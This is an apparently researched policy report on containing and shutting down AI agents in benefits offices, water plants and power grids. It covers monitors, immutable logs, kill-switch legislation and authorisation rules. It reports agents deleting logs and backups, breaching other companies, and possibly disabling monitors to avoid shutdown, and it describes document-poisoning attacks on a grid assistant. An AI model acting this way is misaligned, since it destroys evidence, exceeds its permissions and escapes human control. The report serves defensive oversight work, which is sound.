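It also needs to know which credentials exist. Robert Saul, who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents, writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) that AI systems create accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories incident responders rely on. He recommends assigning a human owner to each credential and testing the procedure for revoking it.

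Deciding to stop an agent can take longer than the technical work of stopping it. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which an analyst detects an intruder using stolen credentials but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had a similar problem in late October 2026, when an intrusion affected databases behind some of its websites. MeriTalk reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at USDA, struggled to find the right contacts because some people he used to work with had left or been affected by workforce cuts. The intrusion had no reported link to an AI agent, but stopping an agent would depend on the same contacts.

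### Actions taken before anyone responds

An agent that takes r actions a minute completes r × (a + h) actions before a person halts it, where a is the number of minutes an alert takes and h is the number of further minutes the person needs to halt the agent. The figures below are illustrative and start from an agent that takes 100 actions a minute.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Actions before the halt |
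|---|---|---|
| Alert after 5 minutes, human response after another 10 | 100 × (5 + 10) | 1,500 |
| Human response time cut to 5 minutes | 100 × (5 + 5) | 1,000 |
| Automatic pause at the alert | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Limit of 10 actions a minute, human response | 10 × (5 + 10) | 150 |
| Limit of 10 actions a minute, automatic pause | 10 × 5 | 50 |

Many of the 1,500 actions would probably be harmless, such as searches, but the office would have to find the others. Checking every action at two minutes each would take 50 hours. If two sub-agents kept running at the original rate for an hour after the halt, they would add 12,000 actions.

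In this example, a speed limit reduces the damage more than an automatic pause does. It also works before anyone notices a problem, and five minutes is an optimistic time for an alert. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident in July, the alert came about three days after the unsanctioned activity began. A speed limit slows legitimate work, but an agent that answers letters rarely needs to make 100 changes a minute.

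Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. That is a good reason to let monitoring software pause an agent without waiting for a person. The drawback is that the monitor will sometimes interrupt tasks wrongly. If it does so once in 1,000 tasks, an office with 5,000 tasks a day will have five false alarms a day to sort out, which is tolerable if the tasks are letters. The agent should also pause if the monitor fails, because an agent could otherwise avoid a shutdown by disabling the monitor.

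### How many requests a person can review

Human approval can prevent a harmful action rather than just cut it short, but it is slow. If an agent takes 100 actions a minute, a lone reviewer has 0.6 seconds to approve each one. If a proper check means spending two minutes reading the letter, opening the file and comparing them with the proposed change, one person can review 30 requests an hour. The agent would produce 6,000 requests an hour, enough to occupy 200 reviewers.

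If the office instead sends one reviewer 120 requests an hour, each gets 30 seconds, and the reviewer has to skip part of the check. Approval then becomes routine, even if the procedure requires a full check. It can become routine at lower volumes too, because errors are rare. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, someone who reviews 180 a day will see a wrong one about once every five or six working days, after hundreds of correct ones. An office can find its own limit by mixing in requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer misses many, the office should send fewer requests.

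Rojas doubts that a person can stay involved in every task as budgets and staffing shrink. At the same event, he suggested keeping people in the loop for "some very important things" and otherwise giving agents only minimal privileges, "so that you can keep a human out of the loop", MeriTalk reports. He would also monitor agents continuously and reduce or remove an agent's permissions if it caused problems.

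This division is sensible if the "very important things" include every irreversible action. But monitoring also needs staff to answer alerts, and Rojas's difficulty in finding colleagues suggests that the same cuts weaken this safeguard.

Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, told Congress in October that AI developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models during tests because there is too much data for people to read, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). An AI reviewer could similarly reduce the benefits agent's 6,000 requests to the 30 that a person has time to examine. That person could then protect claimants only from errors in those 30, so the office should also have someone check a random sample of the rest.

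### Reversible and irreversible actions

Approval is most valuable before an action that the office can't reverse. Whether it can reverse an action often depends on preparations made long before. In 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, wiped the company's live database, along with the backups, after finding that some credentials didn't match during routine work, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation.

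Deleting a database is serious but usually reversible, because the operator can restore a backup. At PocketOS, the agent could delete the backups too. A public body therefore needs at least one backup that the agent cannot delete with any of its credentials, and it has to practise restoring from that backup.

Restoring even a good backup can erase legitimate work along with the agent's errors. If the benefits office makes a copy at midnight and the agent starts corrupting files at two in the afternoon, restoring the copy also erases the clerks' work from that day. The office can avoid this by recording the old value and the identity of whoever made the change each time a file is changed. It can then reverse only the agent's changes. It still has to check for later decisions based on the false values, such as a payment a clerk approved after the agent changed the recorded rent.

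Some irreversible actions become reversible if the office delays them. A mail server can hold the agent's messages for an hour, and a database can mark a file as deleted and keep it for 30 days. Delays don't suit every action, because a claimant facing eviction may need an answer today. They help only if someone notices the error in time and the agent can't cancel the delay.

Many effects on people are as irreversible as a disclosure. If an error in a file stops someone's benefits, the office can correct the file and pay the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Approvals should therefore depend on how an action affects people as well as on whether a technician can restore the data.

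### When stopping an agent does harm

If an agent handles most of a benefits office's post, stopping it also stops the work. According to Saul, organisations often improvise during an incident and cause more damage than the attacker did. An abrupt halt can leave other systems in an inconsistent state. For example, the benefits agent might be halted after it has stopped an old payment but before it has started the new one, and the claimant would receive nothing until somebody noticed.

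He recommends deciding in advance what each system does for the organisation, how staff could contain it, what the organisation would lose under each option and who has the authority to accept that loss. For the benefits agent, the mildest option might be to remove its right to send mail and let it continue drafting replies. If the agent is corrupting files, the office should remove its right to change them, even though the backlog will grow. Returning to an earlier version of the model is useful if an update caused the fault, but not if a hidden instruction in a hostile letter did, because the earlier version might follow it too.

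Manual fallback requires people who can still do the job. If an agent answers 1,000 letters a day and a clerk can answer 40, replacing the agent would take 25 clerks. With ten, the office would fall behind by 600 letters a day, so it would need a rule for finding the urgent ones. The clerks also need their own access to the database, current written instructions and a list of the tasks the agent left unfinished. Clerks who have spent two years approving drafts may have forgotten how to calculate an entitlement, so the office should have them regularly do some of the work by hand. Operators of physical plant also need ways to run the equipment without the agent.

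Only 29% of executives in the Market Connections survey reported having a documented shutdown procedure.

### Records the agent cannot alter

Stopping an agent and reversing its actions both depend on knowing what it did. In the Five Eyes example, an agent deleted firewall logs for an insider. Halting the agent afterwards would not restore the record of who had connected through the firewall, so the operator might not know which other systems to check.

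To prevent this, the firewall should send each entry to a separate log server as soon as it creates it. An overnight copy would give the agent hours to delete the original. The log server should accept new entries and refuse changes or deletions, and it should use credentials that neither the agent nor its usual administrators hold.

A hash chain can expose tampering by whoever runs the log server. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry eᵢ gets a code calculated from the entry and the previous code, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ). To hide a change to an old entry, someone would have to recalculate its code and every later one. An intruder with full control of the server could do that, so the office should regularly deposit the latest code with another organisation. A chain does not show whether an entry was true or reveal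 an event that nobody logged.

For that reason, the office should record events in the systems the agent acts on, as well as in the agent's software. The Mitiga executive advises treating an agent's account of what it did as a claim rather than evidence. If the agent reports that it sent one letter and the mail server recorded three, investigators should rely on the server's record.

The server's record doesn't show why the agent sent the other two letters. To find out, investigators need the text in the model's context, the model's version, and the actions it requested, including those that other systems refused. Running the task again may not recover this information, because an AI system can produce different outputs in similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov notes in its account of the NIST workshop.

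These records can also expire too soon. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal arrived about a week before 90-day logs would have expired. A year would be a safer minimum for records of what an agent changed or sent.

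Keeping everything for a year also has risks, because a full record of an agent's context includes every claimant's file the agent opened. An intruder could get information from one log that would otherwise take thousands of searches to collect. The office could keep the list of actions for a year but delete the full text sooner, restrict access to that text more tightly, and suspend its deletion once an investigation begins.

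### The October 2026 practices

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices cover much of this section's topic. The examples in the table draw partly on a summary by the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
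|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build readiness to respond | Restrict network access to a list of permitted destinations; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Keep refused requests; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
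| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Send timelines and transcripts to affected organisations |

The practices centre on the "control incident", in which an agent's uninstructed actions compromise the operator's limits. These limits may be explicit or implicit, so an operator can't dismiss an incident just because no written rule forbade the action. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cyber security incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The harm in a control incident need not involve hacking, and could be an unauthorised payment or movement of machinery.

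A near miss is an event that was not a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the benefits agent tried to email a file to a stranger without being instructed to, and the mail server blocked the message, the office would have a near miss to investigate. Recording these events helps an office find weaknesses before anyone is harmed.

Organisations should have shutdown policies for control failures and for monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before a restart, they should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. Replaying the incident helps with this check, but it shows only whether the new controls work against the route the agent took last time.

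The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy them. The Mitiga executive objects that this neglects the victims. By his count, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half of those cases reached an outside party. Victims such as Services Australia were not training or testing any agent.

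The criticism is partly right. The document recommends that developers notify affected parties, including those whose systems an agent only passed through, and set up channels for receiving their reports. But it gives those parties little help with their own response. It advises developers to revoke credentials they control, so a public body would have to find and cancel any token an agent had obtained for its database. The executive also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its scaffolding, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. An agency that uses a vendor's hosted agent may have no independent evidence except its own account records.

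The practices carry no penalties, though the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether an organisation acted reasonably.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill before the U.S. Congress, would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. They would also have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department could order a company to act, but the company, not the government, would carry out the order.

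The bill covers AI systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing power in development. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Before an emergency order, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include:

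- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

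Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. On 26 November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it hasn't passed by then, a member would have to reintroduce it.

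The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents were being tested when the breach happened. A lawyer could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents break into another company, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the main model.

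In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to stop cyber intrusions quickly. He also says companies might do only the legal minimum. His point about speed is strong, because an agent taking 100 actions a minute would take 144,000 during one day of consultation between departments. The duty to maintain a working shutdown capability is more useful, because a company could use that capability without waiting for an order.

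Neither the duty nor an order would complete a shutdown at the benefits office. If the developer stopped the model, the agent would make no new requests, but its access tokens would remain valid and its midnight payment run would still start. If the office ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer could not stop it. An order could also cut off a service that was not at fault. Under the bill, the department is to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but developers have to notify users only "to the extent practicable", so an agency might not learn of the order until its agent stops responding.

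## Agents in physical infrastructure

If an agent in a benefits office stops responding, letters pile up until someone restarts it or clerks take over. A water treatment plant can't pause like this, because households keep drawing water while engineers look for the fault. The treatment process has to stay safe whether the agent stops working or keeps running and gives wrong instructions.

### How operational technology differs from office computing

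Operational technology often runs day and night, so engineers get few chances to test a change or install an update. Much of the equipment is also old. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, notes that many plants rely on equipment that lacks standard data formats and computing capacity. Many older controllers execute any command that reaches them, because their designers assumed that only trusted machines would share the network. These controllers can't check an agent's identity or rights, so a separate device in front of them has to.

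Timing requirements are also stricter. A controller might read its sensors and adjust a valve ten times a second. If a language model took three seconds to produce a command, the controller would complete 30 cycles in that time, and the command might no longer suit the state of the process.

Errors can also damage the plant itself, as when a valve closes too quickly and bursts a pipe.

### From the business network to the controller

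Engineers usually describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels. The table adapts the version in the CISA guidance and adds examples from a water plant.

| Level | Contents | Water plant example | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Business networks | Billing and planning | Improving business processes, analysing exported plant data |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Archive of sensor readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
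| 2 | Local supervision | Control-room screens | Spotting early signs of faulty equipment |
| 1 | Controllers | Computer that sets a dosing pump's speed | Detecting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a safe state |
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensor, pump, valve | Supplying data |

According to CISA, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive machine learning, which learns from past data to forecast a number or flag an unusual reading. Large language models and the agents built on them typically work at levels 4 and 5. A small model that flags unusual vibration in a pump is a different technology from an agent that reads maintenance reports and decides what to do next, although vendors may call both "AI".

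Hazardous processes also have a safety system that operates independently of these levels, with its own sensors, logic and means of stopping equipment. If the pressure in a tank passes a fixed limit, the safety system trips the process, meaning it forces the equipment into a safe state, for example by cutting power to a pump. If the safety system shared sensors with the main controller, a false reading would affect both. An agent that can change the trip limit, or the readings the trip depends on, removes this protection.

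### Advice, limited settings and direct control

An agent that only reads data and gives advice can affect the physical process only through a person, but that person may follow bad advice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps power grid staff diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts one of the documents it consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools then reuse the same false information.

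An advisory agent can also do harm by not reporting a problem, such as a pump that is about to fail. Operators can catch some errors by checking the agent's advice against evidence from other sources. CISA suggests training staff to do this with other sensors or their own senses.

An agent with more authority can change settings, while separate equipment rejects any value outside a fixed range. If the agent makes a mistake or is hijacked, it can still set any value within the range, at any time and in any order. For example, it could switch a pump on and off every few minutes until the motor wears out. The equipment therefore has to limit how often and how fast a setting changes, as well as its value, and the agent must not be able to change those limits.

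An agent with direct control operates pumps and valves itself or rewrites the controller's program. A wrong output takes effect immediately, and the safety system may be the only remaining barrier. That system responds only to dangers its designers foresaw. A hijacked agent could also trigger safety shutdowns on purpose. Each shutdown might protect the equipment, but repeated shutdowns would soon prevent the plant from supplying its customers.

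### A water treatment plant

Suppose a plant disinfects water with chlorine, normally adding 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Impurities use up 1.2 mg/L, and the remaining 0.8 mg/L, called the residual, protects the water on its way to the tap. An agent may set the dose anywhere from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L, and a separate controller rejects other values. A safety system with its own sensor stops water from leaving the plant if the residual falls below 0.4 mg/L or rises above 4.0 mg/L. These figures are illustrative and shouldn't guide a real plant.

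| Event | Chlorine used up (mg/L) | Requested dose (mg/L) | Residual (mg/L) | Dose controller | Safety system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Accepts | No trip |
| Agent misplaces a decimal point | 1.2 | 20.0 | Unchanged | Rejects | No trip |
| Agent lowers the dose during a storm | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0 | Accepts | Trips |
| Agent keeps the dose high for months | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | Accepts | No trip |
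| Agent makes the water more alkaline | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Accepts | No trip |

The dose controller stops the gross error but not the one during the storm. Heavy rain washes more impurities into the river, so the plant needs 2.7 mg/L of chlorine to keep the usual residual. The agent might overestimate the remaining chlorine and lower the dose because of a false or outdated maintenance note that the chlorine sensor reads too low. The safety system keeps the untreated water from leaving the plant, but it also cuts off the supply until staff correct the dose. If the safety system shared a faulty sensor with the agent, it might not trip.

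Neither barrier stops the agent from keeping the dose at 3.0 mg/L for months. Chlorine reacts with impurities to form by-products, some of which may harm people who drink them for years. The residual sensor doesn't measure these by-products, so the plant would need laboratory tests to detect them.

The last case arises from two settings that are each within their limits. Suppose the agent can also set the water's pH, a measure of how acidic or alkaline it is, between 7.0 and 8.5. Chlorine in water takes two forms, one a much stronger disinfectant than the other. The share in the stronger form is roughly 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − 7.5)), which is about 76% at pH 7.0 and 9% at pH 8.5. Raising the pH from 7.0 to 8.5 therefore reduces the amount of the stronger form in a chlorine residual of 0.8 mg/L from 0.61 mg/L to 0.07 mg/L. If the sensor measures both forms together, its reading stays at 0.8 mg/L.

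A rule that sets a minimum level of disinfection would work better than a narrower range of allowed doses. If the plant allowed only 1.8 to 2.2 mg/L, the controller would reject the 2.7 mg/L that the storm requires and still accept 1.8 mg/L, which would leave no residual. The separate controller could instead use the residual, the pH and the time the water spends in the tank to calculate the level of disinfection, and reject any combination that falls below the minimum. It would need its own measurements to do this.

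The plant could also limit how fast the dose falls. With a limit of 0.1 mg/L an hour, a drop from 2.0 to 1.5 mg/L would take five hours, which would give staff time to notice. Increases could be faster, because a plant may need more chlorine quickly after a storm.

### How power companies use agents

The clearest published example of an operator using agents is in planning. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* describes agents that help the US utility Duke Energy study how new power stations would affect its grid. The agents prepare data and run the utility's existing simulation software, and engineers make the final decisions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells the service, claims that data preparation now takes hours instead of about two weeks.

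The need is clear from projects that entered operation in the United States in 2025, which had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process. A planning error can still overload a line years later, but engineers have time to find the error first.

Several projects closer to grid operation are still research. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy has funded a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks. The same programme includes models trained on voltages, power and frequency instead of text. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that a national laboratory plans to test AI tools for grid operators in its own operations centre. The tools combine machine learning with knowledge of physics, partly because language models make things up.

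Older forms of AI already have some control over equipment. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* notes that grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that other systems automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings. The researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that the building systems more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. These results support automated control for a narrow task, but they don't show that a language model agent could do it safely.

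None of these examples shows a language model agent directly controlling power equipment. Most are announcements by developers and funders, so they can't rule it out, and none covers water, transport or health. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", without distinguishing agents that give advice from those that control equipment.

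Regulators are only starting to find out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. The order covers gas, water and electricity, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among current uses. Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a similar review because the extent of utilities' AI use isn't public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

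*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". That is one person's judgement, but without records of what its AI system read and did, a utility couldn't trace a bad switching decision back to a corrupted document.

### The August 2026 review

The grid assistant example comes from a review by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They searched academic databases, conference papers, government reports and industry publications from January 2015 to January 2026, and followed up references. They screened 250 records, kept 226, and sorted them using 50 questions about how AI changes security risks in infrastructure.

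Such a high share suggests that most of the selection happened before the formal screening. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting involved judgement, and that the number of sources on a risk doesn't show how often the risk occurs. Of the sources they kept, 157 dealt with new abilities for attackers and defenders, but only 23 dealt with failures that spread from one system to another.

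Their main finding is a mismatch between security research and the conditions in which infrastructure operates. They describe five gaps:

- Tempo: researchers measure what AI can do in controlled settings, while operators have to validate and approve each response to an attack.
- Visibility: researchers often assume they can inspect the data and the model, but operators often depend on vendors' components that they can't examine.
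- Scope: test systems usually have clear boundaries, whereas a real failure can pass from a power grid to the water plants it supplies.
- Oversight: research designs often count the presence of a human as a safeguard, but an operator needs the information and authority to overrule the AI.
- Capacity: prototypes often assume expert staff and mature tools, which many operators are still building up.

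The review therefore recommends judging a safeguard by how long unsafe behaviour lasts before it is contained, including the wait for someone to approve a response.

The review recommends "bounded deployment" as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. The operator limits in advance what the AI may do, what it can connect to and how much damage it could cause. People approve important actions, and the plant can reverse changes and run without the AI. The review recommends this because operators may be unable to overrule a system that is hard to understand and acts faster than they do, and a failure may spread before they respond.

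This reasoning is persuasive, though it is based on how failures could develop rather than on a comparison of accident rates. It also fits the water example, where the damage depended mainly on which commands equipment outside the agent would accept.

Limits on each agent may not protect a network of many operators. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid. As they increased the number of operators with AI, the grid's overall performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected actions. This can happen without any operator breaking a limit, so testing also has to cover how the operators' systems behave together. The result comes from a simulation, but it concerns the kind of risk for which the review found the fewest sources.

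### The CISA principles

CISA and its partners published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. They ask operators to understand AI, consider whether they need it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Companies that sell security products to infrastructure operators contributed to the guidance, although much of its advice, such as checking first whether an established tool would do the job, requires no special product.

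CISA is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they are unreliable and tend to invent plausible answers. This applies to safety trips, and it should also apply to chlorine dosing, since too low a dose can make people ill.

The guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but it doesn't ban AI from control. It also advises them to add safety thresholds and points for human intervention where AI updates a controller's logic, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval therefore suits settings that change over hours, such as the chlorine dose. Approval is impossible for decisions made within fractions of a second, so the operator has to rely on conventional automation and the safety system.

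For advisory uses, the guidance recommends a design that sends data out of the plant's network without giving the AI persistent access to the network. A hijacked agent on the business network then can't send a command to a pump. But the plant loses some security, because the exported data may include network diagrams and safety information that would help an attacker plan.

If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual operation. At the water plant, a conventional controller could take over and adjust the dose to the measured residual. Simply halting the agent could leave its last setting in place, which would be dangerous if the setting was wrong.

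Before any of this, operators should test the system away from the live plant, first on simple test equipment and later with real controllers. Some operators will have to test AI they did not request, because certain industrial devices now come with AI built in, which may need an internet connection to work.

### Binding sector rules

In the United States, companies that own or operate the high-voltage grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and a federal regulator approves. The standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open a circuit breaker would bring its system under these rules, while one that prepares connection studies over several days probably would not. Companies must control network access to covered systems, authorise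 users and record configuration changes. The standards don't apply to water plants.

The CIP-015-1 standard requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks for unusual activity. An opinion article in Utility Dive argues that AI makes compliance hard to prove. In its hypothetical example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool reduces them to 500. An auditor may ask why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, and most utilities couldn't answer. Keeping the dismissed events and checking a sample of them would reduce the problem.

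The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors including energy, transport, health and drinking water, and each member state puts it into national law. It sets general duties that also apply when an organisation uses an agent:

- manage security risks, including those from suppliers
- control access to systems
- plan how to keep services running during an incident
- have senior management approve these measures
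- send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so an outage could be reportable even if an agent caused it and no attacker was involved. The directive doesn't specify which settings an agent may change.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such systems must keep automatic logs and let a person bring them to a safe stop, and their operators must assign trained people to oversee them. The Act's text, as adopted in 2024, leaves some doubt about whether an agent that adjusts chlorine in a water supply counts as a safety component. The general definition includes parts whose failure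 endangers health, but the explanatory notes focus on systems that protect infrastructure and aren't needed for it to function.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review. Until December 2027, a European water company can let an agent set chlorine doses without meeting the Act's requirement for a safe way to halt it, although NIS2 still obliges the company to manage the security risk.

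## What government security approvals cover

Before a US federal agency uses an AI agent, a senior official has to accept the risk by granting an authorisation to operate, as for any other federal information system. The process, which is much older than AI agents, checks the computers, accounts and networks around an agent fairly well, but does little to establish how the agent will use them.

### From system boundary to signature

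NIST sets out the process in its Risk Management Framework. Suppose the benefits office belongs to a federal agency and wants approval for the agent that handles its post.

The office first defines the system's boundary, meaning the hardware, software and services the approval will cover. Connected systems with their own approvals stay outside it. The claims database and the mail server probably already have their own approvals, so the new boundary might contain only the scaffolding, the agent's memory and the server they run on. The office then documents each connection to a system outside the boundary.

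This works well for software that uses each connection for one fixed purpose, but an agent can carry text from any tool to any other. With n tools, the office documents n connections, but information can take n × (n − 1) routes between them, which means six routes for three tools and 90 for ten. Giving a three-tool agent access to a calendar adds one connection and six routes, including one from the case files to an invitation that outsiders can read. Adding a tool may take only a change of settings, especially with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The approval should list the agent's tools and its rights in each, and require a review before anyone adds tools or rights.

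Next, the office separately rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings determines its starting list of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The low list has about 150 controls, the moderate list about 290 and the high list about 370. Only the moderate and high lists include least privilege and control of information flows. An office that rated the agent on the small amount of data it stores, rather than the claimants' files it can access, might choose the low list and miss both controls.

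The catalogue has requirements relevant to all five of the controls an agent needs, but each leaves something open:

| Control | Example from SP 800-53 | What the office still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and access limits | AC-6, least privilege | Which rights each letter requires, as opposed to the job as a whole |
| Information separation | AC-4, information flow enforcement | How to label text once it mixes in the model's context |
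| Isolation | SC-7, boundary protection | Which permitted services offer an indirect way out |
| Shutdown | IR-4, incident handling | How to stop sub-agents and queued jobs |
| Independent records | AU-9, protection of audit information | How much of the model's context to keep |

An assessor then examines documents, interviews staff and tests the controls. To check that the agent can't open personnel files, the assessor can log in with its credentials and try. If the database denies access, it will keep doing so unless someone changes its settings. A model's output varies, so an attack that works once in 50 attempts will usually fail in a single test. The assessor's usual methods therefore suit enforceable limits such as database permissions, but one good answer from the model shouldn't count as a passed control.

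The authorising official receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. These documents may cover a late software update in detail but omit the risk that a fraudulent letter could get a claimant's address changed. A cautious official could approve the agent for 90 days without permission to send mail, and ask for evidence of its errors before extending the approval.

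Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that officials may also have a legal reason for caution. In publicly known cases, agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so such harm is now foreseeable. In their view, a responsible public official could not authorise an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. Their argument draws on negligence law from several countries, mostly from cases that don't involve AI agents, and it supports their own proposal for a legal registry of agents. Still, an official who approved an agent without a tested way to revoke its access would find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

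### Changes after approval

After approval, the office has to monitor the system and assess the security effects of any significant change. It can control changes to its own software, but if the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the vendor may update it, or retire the approved version and require customers to move to another. Neither changes anything on the office's computers, so a scan for missing updates won't detect it.

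The new model may be better at answering letters and at finding a way round a refused request. The assessor's tests of the database and the mail server remain valid because those systems haven't changed, but any tests of the model's behaviour are out of date. The office therefore needs to know which version it is using and to repeat the behaviour tests before it switches. Notice periods are a matter for the vendor contract.

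Formally reassessing the whole system after every model update would be slow, and it could keep an agency on an older model that is more likely to follow hidden instructions. It would be better to let the agency switch models quickly as long as the agent's tools and rights stay the same and the new model passes a fixed set of tests. If a new version needs more rights, the official should decide again whether to approve the system.

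### How agencies reuse a cloud assessment

FedRAMP, a programme at the General Services Administration, lets agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing their own. An independent assessor checks the service against a common set of controls based on SP 800-53, and a 2022 law requires agencies to presume the assessment is adequate. Each agency still authorises its own use of the service.

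The saving is real because a benefits office lacks the staff and access to inspect a large cloud company's data centres. The assessment covers areas such as the provider's staff checks, encryption and software updates. It helps protect claimants' files from the provider's employees and other customers.

FedRAMP's approval leaves the customer responsible for its accounts, settings and whatever it builds on the service. If the benefits agent opens the wrong file, follows a hidden instruction or misstates an entitlement, the cloud may still be working as the assessor found it. The office also has to check that the approval includes the AI service it wants, because a provider may sell some services that the approval doesn't cover. Similarly, the Pentagon's chat portal is cleared for sensitive unclassified data, which determines what staff may type into it, but the clearance doesn't cover an agent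 that someone later connects to the same model.

### Guidance for agents

NIST's main attempt to adapt the process is a set of control overlays. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a ready-made selection of controls for a particular kind of system, with extra guidance on applying them. An agent overlay could, for example, include guidance for every assessor to check for indirect routes between tools, so each agency wouldn't have to work this out alone.

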